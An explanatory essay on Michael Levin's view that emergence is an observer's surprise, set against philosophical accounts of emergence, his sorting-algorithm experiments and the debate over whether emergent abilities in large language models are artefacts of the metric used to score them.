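# Michael Levin's observer-relative account of emergence and claims of emergent abilities in AI

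## What emergence means, and what was claimed of language models

The biologist Michael Levin defines emergence as a measure of how much a system surprises an observer who already knows its parts and the rules they follow. Levin directs the Allen Discovery Center at Tufts University, where he studies how cells, tissues and machines solve problems. In a 2024 interview with Curt Jaimungal for Theories of Everything, *Consciousness, Biology, Universal Mind, Emergence, Cancer Research*, he describes his lab's work on cancer, regeneration and small synthetic organisms as parts of one effort to understand minds in unfamiliar bodies.

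Levin's view bears on a dispute in AI. Since 2022, researchers have argued over whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, gain "emergent abilities" as they grow. These are abilities that appear suddenly and that nobody could have predicted from smaller models. If Levin is right, calling an ability unpredictable is partly a statement about the people trying to predict it.

### Weak and strong emergence

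A salt crystal is rigid, so pushing one face also moves the opposite face. No single atom in it is rigid. The laws governing the atoms favour no position or direction in space, but the atoms settle into a lattice that does, and this lattice makes the crystal rigid. Physicists call a property like this emergent because the whole has it but none of the parts do.

Philosophers sort emergent properties by how they can be derived from the parts. A weakly emergent property follows from the parts and their rules but is hard to foresee. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, called this form of emergence "innocent", and on his criterion the property can be derived only by simulating the system step by step. A strongly emergent property can't be derived from the parts even in principle. Some philosophers think consciousness is strongly emergent. Levin rejects the division because he thinks emergent properties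 differ only in how surprising they are.

Only weak emergence is at issue with language models. A model is a long list of numbers plus instructions for multiplying and adding them, so anyone with the numbers and enough computers can work out what it will do with a given text. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, rules out strong emergence for deep learning in its explainer on emergence.

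The AI papers trace their use of the word to the physicist Philip Anderson. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that someone who has those laws can work upward from them and rebuild the rest of science. His most striking example is superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance in some very cold materials. Physicists had every law they needed to explain it for 30 years before anyone did. He also described a mechanism by which a very large collection of atoms can settle into a state with less symmetry than the laws it obeys, as a crystal does. The transition becomes mathematically sharp in the limit of infinitely many particles.

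None of that depends on the observer, though what an observer finds puzzling depends on what they are used to. Anderson also remarked that an intelligent gaseous creature on Jupiter might find an ordinary crystal more baffling than superfluid helium.

### Emergence for an observer

Other writers had defined emergence relative to an observer decades before Levin. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen was doing so by 1978, and Peter Cariani developed the idea under the name "emergence relative to a model". In this account, an observer picks some quantities to measure and uses them to build a model, anything from a hunch to a formal theory, that predicts what the system will do. The predictions hold for a while, but then the system departs from them and she has to repair the model.

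Cariani (2009), in *Strategies for creating new informational primitives in minds and machines*, distinguishes two cases by how the observer repairs her model. If she can predict the system again using the categories she already had, the system has only recombined old elements. If she has to start measuring something new, the system has produced a new kind of element. Cariani (1997), in *L’émergence de nouveaux signaux primitifs dans les systèmes neuronaux*, had compared the first case to writing new strings of letters and the second to adding a letter to the alphabet. He also proposed counting new elements by the dimension of the observer's model, which rises by one for each independent quantity she has to add.

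Bonabeau and Dessalles (1997), in *Detection and emergence*, went further and placed emergence "entirely on the observer's side". They treat an observer as a set of detectors, devices that answer yes or no, and ask how long a description of the system she needs. When a new detector fires, the description ought to get longer, since there is one more thing to report. Sometimes it gets shorter. A listener who recognises a word can stop listing the sounds that make it up. Emergence, for Bonabeau and Dessalles, is that drop:

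$$C_{t+\Delta t}(S \mid T, D_1, \dots, D_k) < C_t(S \mid T, D_1, \dots, D_{k-1})$$

Here *C* is the complexity of the description of system *S*, *T* stands for the observer's descriptive tools, and *D*₁ to *D*ₖ are her detectors, of which *D*ₖ has just fired. On this account, emergence occurs for the observer when she finds the description that makes sense of her failed prediction, whereas Levin places it at the failure itself.

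A more practical version came from artificial life, the field that builds lifelike systems in software and robots. Researchers there had got into the habit of calling any odd result emergent. In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère (1999) proposed a test with three conditions: design, observation and surprise. A designer has built the system by specifying local interactions between its parts in one language. An observer who knows that design fully describes the running system's global behaviour in a different language. The causal link between the local interactions and the global behaviour is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

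Langton's ant passes the test. The ant is a marker that moves over a grid of black and white squares. On a black square it paints the square white and turns left; on a white square it paints the square black and turns right. After thousands of steps it begins to lay down a repeating strip, called a "highway", that extends indefinitely, though no rule specifies one. A wall-following robot fails, because its designer gave it two behaviours, seeking walls and avoiding obstacles, and anyone who knows this can work out that it will follow walls. Ronald and colleagues thought that a well-known simulation of flocking birds was a clear case of emergence when it appeared in 1987, but by 1999 one could argue that the same program no longer passed, because wide use in computer graphics had made the technique familiar.

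If a system loses a property because people have got used to it, the property looks like a fact about people, and one can take that as a reason to reject the test. Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, avoid the difficulty by classifying kinds of emergence by the relations between levels of description, without asking whether anything is "novel" or "unexpected". Ronald and colleagues have a partial answer to the objection, though. They care less about the initial surprise than about how hard the observer has to work to get rid of it. They also suggest that someone who defines emergence as departure from a model would want to write down her expectations before diagnosing it, which would let other people check them.

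In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) later applied the test to neural networks that classify patterns such as handwritten characters. The networks passed because an observer who knows every connection and weight still cannot fully explain how the network handles a character it was not trained on, or predict the result without doing the exact computation. Ronald and Sipper call the engineer's position "unsurprising surprise" because she expects the network to work but cannot say how it does. Large language models are also neural networks, but much larger ones.

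### Emergent abilities in language models

A language model takes in text as tokens, each a word or part of one, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. During training, a program compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make that token more likely. The loss is the average prediction error, so a lower loss is better. Scale means the size of the model or of its training, measured in parameters, data or computation.

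Loss falls very regularly with scale. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) cites curves that hold across more than seven orders of magnitude, so researchers can often train a few small models and predict the loss of a much larger one. But people use models for tasks such as answering questions or translating sentences, and to measure how well a model does these, they need a metric, a rule that turns its outputs into a score. A common metric is exact match, which gives 1 if the whole answer is right and 0 otherwise. Scores like this do not always change as smoothly with scale as loss does.

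Wei and colleagues collected cases of abilities they call emergent, meaning that larger models have them and smaller ones lack them. They add that nobody could have predicted such abilities simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a graph, performance stays near chance up to some threshold of scale and then rises well above chance. They liken this to a phase transition and trace the idea of emergence back to Anderson through an essay by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt. The link to Anderson is loose. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) point out in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in his sense, which concerns new laws at a higher level.

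One example is performance on MMLU, a set of 57 tests in subjects such as history and law. Models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models of 70 to 280 billion did much better. Techniques could also count as emergent. Having a model write out its intermediate steps worked better than asking for the answer directly only once models reached around 100 billion parameters.

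The most often cited case is three-digit addition. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in several sizes and had each one add pairs of numbers below 1,000. Accuracy was 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), notes a "significant jump" in arithmetic between the two largest models. On a benchmark that mixes such sums with subtraction and two-digit multiplication, Wei and colleagues place the threshold at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and 68 billion for Google's LaMDA. They say the threshold is not a fixed property of the ability and that better training data could lower it.

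Newer models replaced all of these long ago, so the figures are historical. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters got every problem right in a set of simple additions. It has fewer parameters than the GPT-3 model that scored 8%. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) gave leading models sums of up to 100 digits. Most of the models were making errors by 20 digits, and they too have since had successors.

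### Sharpness and unpredictability

CSET separates the claim about addition into two parts, that the ability arrived suddenly and that nobody could have predicted it. The one-line definition in Wei and colleagues' paper includes neither. CSET remarks that, taken literally, the definition would make a professional basketball player's skills emergent because he lacked them at age five, even though he developed them through years of small improvements.

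Whether an ability emerges sharply depends on the shape of the curve of performance against model size. The evidence for GPT-3 is thin because OpenAI tested no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters. The ability may have jumped somewhere in that gap or improved steadily over the thirteenfold increase in size, and three numbers are too few to show which. Exact match also gives no credit for an answer with two of its three digits right. Wei and colleagues warned that this metric could make steady progress look like a jump, and Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) later based their argument that emergent abilities are a mirage on this point.

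Whether an ability is unpredictable depends on the observer's data and method of prediction. Suppose someone in 2020 had only the scores at 6 and 13 billion parameters. If they plotted the scores against the number of parameters, a straight line through them would pass 100% well before 175 billion. If they plotted them against the logarithm of that number, as researchers usually do, the line would reach about a third at 175 billion. The actual score at that size was 80%, between the two forecasts. Wei and colleagues argue that because an ability is "absent in smaller models", it "cannot be predicted by extrapolating", but this follows only for an observer who has nothing except that one curve and a particular way of extending it.

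Abruptness and unpredictability don't imply each other. Water freezes abruptly at a known temperature, and a gradual change can still surprise everyone.

Wei and colleagues give a better example of experts getting it wrong. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given a single worked example. GPT-3's developers suspected the model's architecture or its training objective, and suggested trying a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without that redesign. Because the developers published their diagnosis before PaLM's result, anyone can check how wrong it was.

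Whether an ability is real doesn't depend on how suddenly it appeared or whether anyone predicted it. For example, a model that gets four out of five sums right can add to that extent.

Some people also use "emergent" more loosely, for any ability that nobody explicitly trained. Berti and colleagues describe this use as a tacit consensus in the media. CSET points out that, by this standard, everything a neural network can do is emergent, because its designers specify only a simple structure and a training procedure. An ability that is emergent in this sense can improve slowly and exactly as forecast. Wei and colleagues move towards the looser sense when they call some tasks unpredictable because training did not explicitly include them.

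## Levin's definition of emergence and what he does with it

Levin gave his definition in the June 2024 Theories of Everything interview, when Jaimungal asked him what separates weak from strong emergence. He answered that emergence is "basically just the measure of surprise for the observer", not something absolutely present or absent.

In Levin's account, a system's behavior is more emergent for an observer the less her predictive model led her to expect it. So the same behavior can be highly emergent for a student and not at all for her teacher, and it stops being emergent for the student once she knows enough to have predicted it.

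Defining emergence in terms of surprise leaves room for strong emergence. Suppose an observer knew every law and had unlimited time to calculate, but still got the answer wrong. Her surprise would then be impossible to remove, which is roughly what philosophers mean by strong emergence. Jaimungal pressed Levin on this by asking whether a cell does anything that nobody could derive from its chemistry, even in principle. Levin said it depends on what "derived" means, and moved on to which explanations are useful. He said one can describe a chess game as movements of particles, but the description is almost no help in playing the next game. That is a good reason to study chess at the level of chess, but it leaves open whether the particles determine everything about the game.

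### Surprise in bits

Information theory has a formula for surprise, which Levin doesn't use but which helps to test his idea. If an observer gave probability *p* to what then happened, its surprisal for her is

$$s = -\log_2 p$$

If the student gave the event one chance in 1,000 and the teacher gave it an even chance, the formula puts the student's surprise at about 10 bits and the teacher's at 1 bit. The same event surprises them by different amounts, as Levin's definition requires.

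Random noise is a problem for Levin's short definition of emergence. Someone who tosses a fair coin 1,000 times, and thinks every sequence equally likely, gets 1,000 bits of surprisal whatever happens, but nobody calls the result emergent. A run of 1,000 heads would also carry 1,000 bits for her, but unlike a typical sequence it would astonish her, because a different model, on which the coin has two heads, predicts it perfectly. The surprise that matters for emergence seems to be surprise at a pattern that a better model would have captured, and the definition doesn't mention patterns.

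The glider in Conway's Game of Life poses the opposite problem, because it is a standard example of emergence but surprises no expert. The game is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears every four steps, shifted one square diagonally. Levin can answer, as Ronald and colleagues did about simulated flocks, that the glider was emergent for the people who first saw it but no longer is. This answer is consistent, but people go on calling gliders emergent long after they stop being surprised, so they probably mean something about the glider itself.

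### Removing the observer, or making her precise

Carroll and Parola want criteria that don't depend on anyone's reaction. What if somebody, they ask, "claims to have expected the emergent behavior all along?" They start with a detailed theory of the parts, a coarser theory of the whole, and a map Φ that turns each detailed state *a* into a coarse one. The coarse theory emerges from the detailed one if it makes no difference whether you run the detailed theory forward and then simplify, or simplify first and run the coarse theory forward:

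$$\Phi(E_{\text{micro}}(a)) = E_{\text{macro}}(\Phi(a))$$

*E* stands for each theory's rule for moving one step ahead in time. Astronomers rely on this when they predict the Earth's orbit from its centre of mass and ignore its atoms.

Carroll and Parola use the length of the shortest computer program that carries out the map instead of novelty. A short formula gives the centre of mass. They say no formula for the glider is much more compact than a list of the cells, so they class it as "incompressible" emergence. They accept that incompressible maps and surprise tend to go together, but the map stays the same when people get used to the behaviour.

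The glider is an odd choice for that class, since a short program can list five cells in all their arrangements. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, by a constant that hardly matters for long descriptions but can exceed the length of short ones. Their equation is easier to defend because, although someone has to choose the map, whether the two routes then give the same result is a fact about the system.

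Abrahão and Zenil (2021), in *Emergence and Algorithmic Information Dynamics of Systems and Observers*, also treat emergence as relative to an observer, which they model as a computing system that holds a formal theory. They prove that, for deterministic systems that move in discrete steps, what is emergent for the observer depends on that theory and not on the observer's programming language, method of measurement or errors in observing. This is close to Levin's view, except that the observer relies on a formal theory rather than a hunch.

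They also prove a result that would require Levin to qualify his view. In some systems, the amount of information that no program can compress grows so fast that every formal theory eventually fails. Some observer may be able to predict any given finite stretch of such a system's behavior, but no observer can predict it forever. This kind of emergence is the same for all observers, though only in the limit as the system runs forever.

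A person who knows the rules of Life perfectly still can't run a million steps in her head. Finzi, Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build that limit into the observer. She may use only programs that finish within a set time, and she picks the program *P* that makes this sum smallest:

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 P(X)\right]$$

The first term is the program's length in bits. The second is the average surprisal that remains when she uses the program to predict the data *X*. Finzi and colleagues call the length of the winning program the data's "epiplexity" for her, meaning the amount of structure she can learn from the data.

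This deals with both hard cases. Coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because a program that treats all sequences as equally likely is very short and all the surprisal stays in the second term. In the Game of Life, an observer with unlimited time needs only the rules and a starting position. An observer with less time may do better with a longer program that describes gliders and their collisions, and she still needs it after gliders stop surprising her. But epiplexity measures what an observer has to learn, which is not quite how Levin defined emergence.

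### The "big book of emergence"

If emergence is surprise, calling something emergent can't explain it, as Levin acknowledges. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Michael Levin*, from 2025, he says of unexpected biological patterns, "Calling them emergent does nothing for a research program." He imagines scientists recording each odd fact they find in a "big book of emergence". He uses the same image in his talk *Beyond complexity & emergence*, where he calls this attitude "mysterian" because it treats the facts as a random collection that nobody can hope to understand.

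The complaint is fair against anyone who offers "emergence" as an explanation. It is less fair to Bedau, who calls a pattern weakly emergent if it can be derived from the parts by simulation, or to Carroll and Parola, who use "emergence" to mean that a coarse theory works. Neither definition explains why a system shows one pattern and not another, but both describe more than an observer's surprise.

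One of Levin's main cases is the xenobot. His group takes cells from a frog embryo and, without changing their genome, lets them assemble on their own into small bodies that move about. Given a supply of loose cells, xenobots push them into piles, and the piles mature into new xenobots that do the same. Selection can explain a tadpole's abilities because it acted on the tadpole's ancestors, but there was no selection for being a good xenobot. Levin knows that some biologists would call the ability a by-product of selection for good frogs. He objects that this gives up the close tie between a particular history and a particular outcome that made evolutionary explanations valuable.

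That overstates the loss. Selection can explain why frog cells stick together and move, and physics may explain what a clump of such cells does in a dish. But somebody still has to trace the steps, because calling the behavior a "by-product" or "emergent" doesn't explain it.

### What the sorting experiment found

Levin wanted a case in which every rule was visible, because someone can always say that living cells contain a mechanism nobody has found yet. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) used three textbook methods for sorting a list of numbers: bubble sort, insertion sort and selection sort. Normally one program controls the whole list, but the researchers also wrote versions in which each number runs its own copy of the method. In their version of bubble sort, for example, a number swaps places with a neighbour if the two are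 in the wrong order.

They then "froze" some numbers so that these didn't always move when the algorithm required it, and added no instructions for dealing with the fault. The self-sorting versions ended with fewer numbers out of order than the usual ones. During sorting, the list sometimes became less ordered before becoming more ordered. Zhang and colleagues call this "delayed gratification" and score it by comparing each gain with the loss before it. For self-sorting bubble sort, the score rose from 0.24 with no frozen numbers to 0.37 with three, while selection sort showed no clear trend. They take the increase as evidence that the backtracking responds to obstacles rather than being random. It may well respond to them, but a frozen number changes which swaps are possible, and that alone could change the score.

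The result Levin stresses most came from mixed lists, in which Zhang and colleagues assigned each number one of two methods at random. The proportion of neighbours using the same method began at about 0.5, rose during sorting and fell back to 0.5 once the list was in order. No rule depends on which method a neighbour uses. They also ran a control in which the two "methods" were identical, and a version with repeated values, so that numbers using the same method could stay together without being out of order.

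| Methods mixed | Peak clustering | Peak in the control | Peak with repeated values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

The control is needed because chance alone produced peaks well above 0.5. The real effect is the difference between the first two columns of figures, which ranges from 0.04 to 0.12 and is statistically significant but modest.

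The clustering also has an ordinary explanation. Selection sort needed about 1,100 swaps to finish, and the other two methods needed about 2,450 and 2,480. Numbers using the faster method can reach their places first and bunch together there until the others catch up. With repeated values, the clusters lasted to the end only in the two mixes that included selection sort, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the difference in efficiency can explain the clustering. They also write that nobody could have predicted it, since no rule refers to a number's method. That doesn't follow, because the method affects how a number moves, so someone who knew the speeds had a reason to expect some clustering.

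Levin goes much further on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He calls the clustering an "intrinsic motivation" of the system, something it does without being asked, and suspects that such effects could supply free computation. He also says that allowing repeated values makes the clustering bigger. In the paper, repeated values changed how long the clusters lasted, but the peaks hardly moved, and two of the three fell slightly.

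There is little published criticism of the experiment. The podcaster Brett Hall has objected that once each number acts for itself, the experimenters are studying a population of simple agents rather than the original algorithm, and researchers have known for decades that such populations produce unexpected patterns. The forum user vladiim relays his argument in *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*. The argument works against the clustering, which can't arise when every number follows the same method, but less well against the backtracking, which Zhang and colleagues also found in the standard versions after freezing some numbers.

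### A space of patterns

As an alternative to the book of emergence, Levin proposes that these surprises come from a structured space of patterns outside the physical world. He already held this view in the 2024 Theories of Everything interview, where he said he didn't think his group had shown any of it to be true. He calls the space Platonic because many mathematicians believe that the truths they discover exist independently of us, as Plato believed of his forms. In *Ingressing Minds* he proposes that the space contains kinds of minds as well as facts about triangles and prime numbers. On this view, a body is an interface through which some of the patterns enter the physical world.

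Levin's argument starts with cicadas that come out of the ground every 13 or 17 years, which makes it hard for predators to match their cycle. These intervals work because 13 and 17 are prime, and no fact of physics or evolution explains why they are prime. So at least one explanation in biology ends with a mathematical fact. Levin thinks the behavior of xenobots and sorting algorithms comes from the same source.

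One can accept Levin's cicada example and still reject the conclusions he draws from it. A mathematical fact can help explain an insect's life cycle without acting on the insect, and facts about primes give little reason to think that minds exist in the same place as those facts. *Constraint, Not Ingression*, a 2026 blog essay, takes this position. It treats mathematics as a powerful means of description with no causal force, and argues that similar forms appear in different materials because similar physical constraints act on them.

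Levin replies to this kind of objection by broadening the idea of a cause. In *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness* he says that A causes B if A gives the most insightful explanation of why B happened and something else didn't. He adds a more familiar test, that changing A would have changed B, and thinks the patterns pass both. The second test is hard to apply here, because he also insists that nothing anyone does could change a mathematical constant. The first depends on what someone finds insightful, and Levin accepts that this makes causation relative to an observer. His account therefore still depends on the observer, through what she finds insightful instead of what surprises her.

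The evidence doesn't single out his account either, because physicalists, idealists and Platonists can all accept the same observations of xenobots without changing their theories. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), for example, accepts that xenobots solve new problems but rejects the Platonic space. It takes the idealist view that mind is fundamental and holds that the organism finds solutions because it is a subject exploring possibilities.

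So far, Levin's space explains little more than the word he rejects. The speeds of the methods can account for the clustering, and saying that the pattern came from elsewhere adds no further prediction. He does have a research programme, which is to map which bodies produce which behaviours well enough to predict what an unfamiliar body will do. He told Fridman that he will have been wrong if a couple of decades of work find no order. A successful map would be an advance on the book of emergence. But a physicalist could draw the same map, and its success would show that the patterns have an order, not that they exist outside the physical world.

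### A measure of emergence from Levin's own laboratory

Levin's group also uses "emergence" in a sense unrelated to surprise. In *Associative conditioning in gene regulatory network models increases integrative causal emergence*, Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin (2025) studied computer models of genes that switch one another on and off. They trained the models much as Pavlov trained dogs, by pairing one stimulus with another, and this raised the models' "causal emergence".

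*The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) applies the same measure to AI agents that learn from rewards and explains how it works. The measure is the amount of information about the future that the whole system's state provides and no subset of its parts does. It is the sum of what the whole predicts about its individual parts and what the whole predicts about itself. Researchers estimate both from records of the system's activity.

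This measure is hard to reconcile with the claim that emergence is only an observer's surprise, because two people who use the same data and method will get the same number even if only one of them expected it. A network also scores highly when its whole state is a good predictor of what comes next, whereas Levin's definition counts an observer's failures to predict.

The two can coexist if they are different ideas that share a name. Causal emergence is relative to a description, because someone has to choose which variables to record and over what interval, but it doesn't depend on what anybody expected. Levin doesn't seem to distinguish the two ideas. In his talk *Beyond complexity & emergence*, he presents the trained networks as becoming more than the sum of their parts, and later says that emergence is whatever we find surprising.

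### What he says about language models

Levin draws a lesson for AI from the sorting experiment. Programmers had studied bubble sort for about 60 years without noticing the behaviour his group reported, so he is frustrated when people who build language models dismiss them as "just linear algebra". His essay *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)* argues more generally that formal models don't capture everything a machine can do. He accepts that programs follow their instructions, and he told Fridman that one can trace every step of the sorting and find no miracle.

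The modest version of this is that knowing an algorithm is different from having worked out its consequences, which doesn't depend on the Platonic space or even on the clustering. With a large language model, nobody has worked out more than a small part of those consequences, so "it only multiplies matrices" is a poor reason to say that a model can't do something. By Levin's definition, calling a behaviour emergent means only that somebody didn't foresee it, so "it's emergent" is an equally poor reason to think that something extraordinary is happening inside the model.

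Levin is sometimes less restrained. He also told Fridman that AI systems may draw on regions of the pattern space that have never had bodies, and that their use of language may be a "red herring" that distracts us from whatever else they are doing. The sorting experiment gives a reason to look for unexpected behaviour in language models, but no evidence about where that behaviour would come from.

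These remarks are about what models might be doing besides the task they were trained for. They don't address benchmark scores that jump as models grow, so applying his definition to those jumps is an inference.

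## The argument that emergent abilities come from the choice of metric

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that many of the jumps Wei and colleagues collected come from how researchers score the answers. As a model grows, its error rate on each token may fall steadily while its score stays near zero and then rises sharply.

### How a smooth loss gives a steep score

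The argument starts from the regular fall of loss with scale. For illustration, Schaeffer and colleagues let the loss per token, ℓ, follow a power law in the number of parameters *N*, with a positive constant *c* and a negative exponent α:

$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}$$

This loss is the model's surprisal at the correct token, with natural logarithms in place of base 2. The probability that the model picks the correct token is therefore

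$$p = e^{-\ell(N)}$$

Now suppose an answer has *L* tokens and the metric is exact match. If each token is right or wrong independently of the others, the model gets the whole answer right with probability

$$p^L = e^{-L\,(N/c)^{\alpha}}$$

A gentler metric is token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer. Leaving aside additions and deletions, its expected value is *L*(1 − *p*). For an answer of five tokens, the two metrics compare as follows:

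| Chance of a correct token | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the model's wrong tokens fall from 2.5 to 1, but exact match rises by only 30 points. Eliminating almost all of the remaining wrong token adds another 62 points. Below 0.5, exact match shows almost no progress. A model with *p* = 0.3 gets about one answer in 400 exactly right, so it will probably score zero on a test of 100 questions. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore list too few test questions as a second cause of apparent jumps, and too few large models as a third.

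The formula also implies that, if you plot exact match against the logarithm of *N*, the curve has the same shape for every *L*, and a longer answer only moves it towards larger models. So answer length can explain why small models seem to make no progress, but how steeply the curve then rises depends on how fast the loss falls.

Schaeffer and colleagues admit in a footnote that the independence assumption is false. In 999 + 1, for example, one missed carry makes several digits wrong. They keep the assumption because it produces curves that look like the published ones. That resemblance is enough to show how a jump could arise, but not to predict a particular score.

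Multiple-choice tests distort measurements of progress in another way. A model scores 1 on a question if it gives the correct option the highest probability, and 0 otherwise. On a question with two options, its score can therefore go from 0 to 1 when the correct option's probability rises from 0.49 to 0.51.

### Three tests

Schaeffer and colleagues first retested GPT-3's arithmetic by having four sizes of the model, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Under exact match, the models seemed to gain the ability suddenly when the answer had four or five digits. Under token edit distance, the same outputs improved steadily with model size. They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model beat chance under exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as *p*ᴸ implies.

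The result with more questions is the stronger evidence, because it uses the original metric and still shows some of the ability in models that supposedly lacked it. It is less certain that the ability grows smoothly, because none of the four models had between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so the new curve has the same kind of gap as the old one.

Schaeffer and colleagues' second test used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. They reasoned that if the jumps came from the models, they should appear under any reasonable metric. An automatic score for sudden rises flagged possible emergence under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. In a list that Jason Wei, first author on the emergent-abilities paper, had labelled by hand, emergence appeared under 4 of the 39. Two of these, multiple-choice grade and exact match, accounted for more than 92% of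 the cases. That share is hard to judge without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics.

They could go further with Google's LaMDA because its outputs were available. When they rescored tasks on which its performance had jumped under multiple-choice grade, this time using the Brier score, the jumps disappeared. For a two-option question, the Brier score is the squared gap between 1 and the probability the model gave to the correct option.

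For the third test, they tried to create emergent abilities in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly with size. When they instead measured the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They saw a similar jump in networks that classify handwritten characters when they gave credit only for getting every character in a sequence right.

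This proves that a metric can produce a jump, but not that metrics produced all the published jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that language models may well have emergent abilities and write that only "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages". A caption in the preprint made the stronger claim that the researcher's metrics "created" emergent abilities, while the published version says that the choice of metric "can" explain them.

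Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports that nobody in the dispute doubts that large models can do things small ones can't. The word "mirage" refers only to the apparently sudden and unpredictable way these abilities arrive.

### The measuring rule and the expectation

Levin and Schaeffer et al. both locate emergence in the person studying the system rather than in the system itself. Levin ties it to what the researcher expected, while Schaeffer et al. tie it to the metric the researcher uses. A steep curve produced by the metric may therefore not be emergent in Levin's sense, because a researcher who understands the metric can expect it.

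GPT-3's three-digit addition shows how. The formula for exact match implies that the negative logarithm of the score follows a power law in *N*, whatever the length of the answer:

$$-\ln(\text{score}) = L\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The scores of 1% at 6.7 billion parameters and 8% at 13 billion give 4.6 and 2.5 on the left-hand side. Extending the same power law to 175 billion parameters gives 0.24, which corresponds to a score of 79%. GPT-3 scored 80%. An observer with this formula would hardly have been surprised, even though she had the same two scores as someone whose straight-line extrapolation was far off.

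This forecast should be treated with caution because it was calculated after the event, and rounding in the two scores alone could put it anywhere from about 68% to 88%. It also requires starting scores above zero. The model's overall loss wouldn't have been enough, because it is an average over all kinds of text and may fall at a different rate from the loss on sums.

OpenAI did something similar in advance for GPT-4. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), the company used smaller runs, with about a thousandth of the computation, to forecast the average logarithm of the model's pass rate on a set of programming problems.

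In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) forecast a large model's accuracy from small models that score almost nothing. They used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and let a stronger model that had seen the solution influence each token the small model wrote. They varied the amount of help, fitted a single curve to accuracy as a function of help and training computation, and used it to forecast accuracy with no help. From models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, they forecast the accuracy of a model trained with 10²³ to within 3 percentage points of the actual 25.9%. The forecast from a standard curve fitted to the small models' unaided scores was 13 points too low.

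By Levin's definition, the large model's 25.9% was more emergent for the researcher with the standard curve than for the one with hints. Schaeffer and colleagues come close to his view when they advise considering a metric's effects before choosing it, "so that one isn't surprised". But their main claim doesn't depend on an observer's expectations, because exact match would give the same steep curve even if everyone had expected it.

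### Tasks that need every step right

Wei objects in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that exact match is often the metric people care about. The answer to 15 + 23 is 38, and he thinks any rule for giving partial credit to 37 would be arbitrary. In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak makes the related point that reasoning often takes many steps, and one mistake can ruin the result. Often nobody knows how to divide a task into steps until someone has solved it, so a researcher could forecast a model's loss precisely without knowing which new tasks it will be able to do.

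The same arithmetic that makes the jump look like an artefact also makes it matter in practice. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to ask how long a task a model can finish with probability *s*:

$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of finishing about 690. A gain of less than one percentage point per step, which would barely change the score on a benchmark of short questions, therefore lets the model complete tasks ten times as long with the same reliability.

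Real models depart from the formula, though. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total of numbers they looked up in a list. The best model in their main comparison was nearly perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below half within 15 turns. Models that answered without reasoning first became more likely to make a mistake when their earlier errors were in their context, so *p* wasn't constant. This didn't happen with models that reasoned first.

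The objection counts against anyone who reads "mirage" as meaning that nothing important happened, because a company that needs a working program gets little from one that is nearly right, even if the number of errors has been falling smoothly. I don't think the objection refutes Schaeffer and colleagues, who accept that the best metric may depend on what people want.

Wei also conceded that a smooth metric would be very significant if it could predict the hard one, but said he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. The forecasts with hints provide roughly that kind of evidence, at least for tasks with worked solutions.

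### A threshold that survives a change of metric

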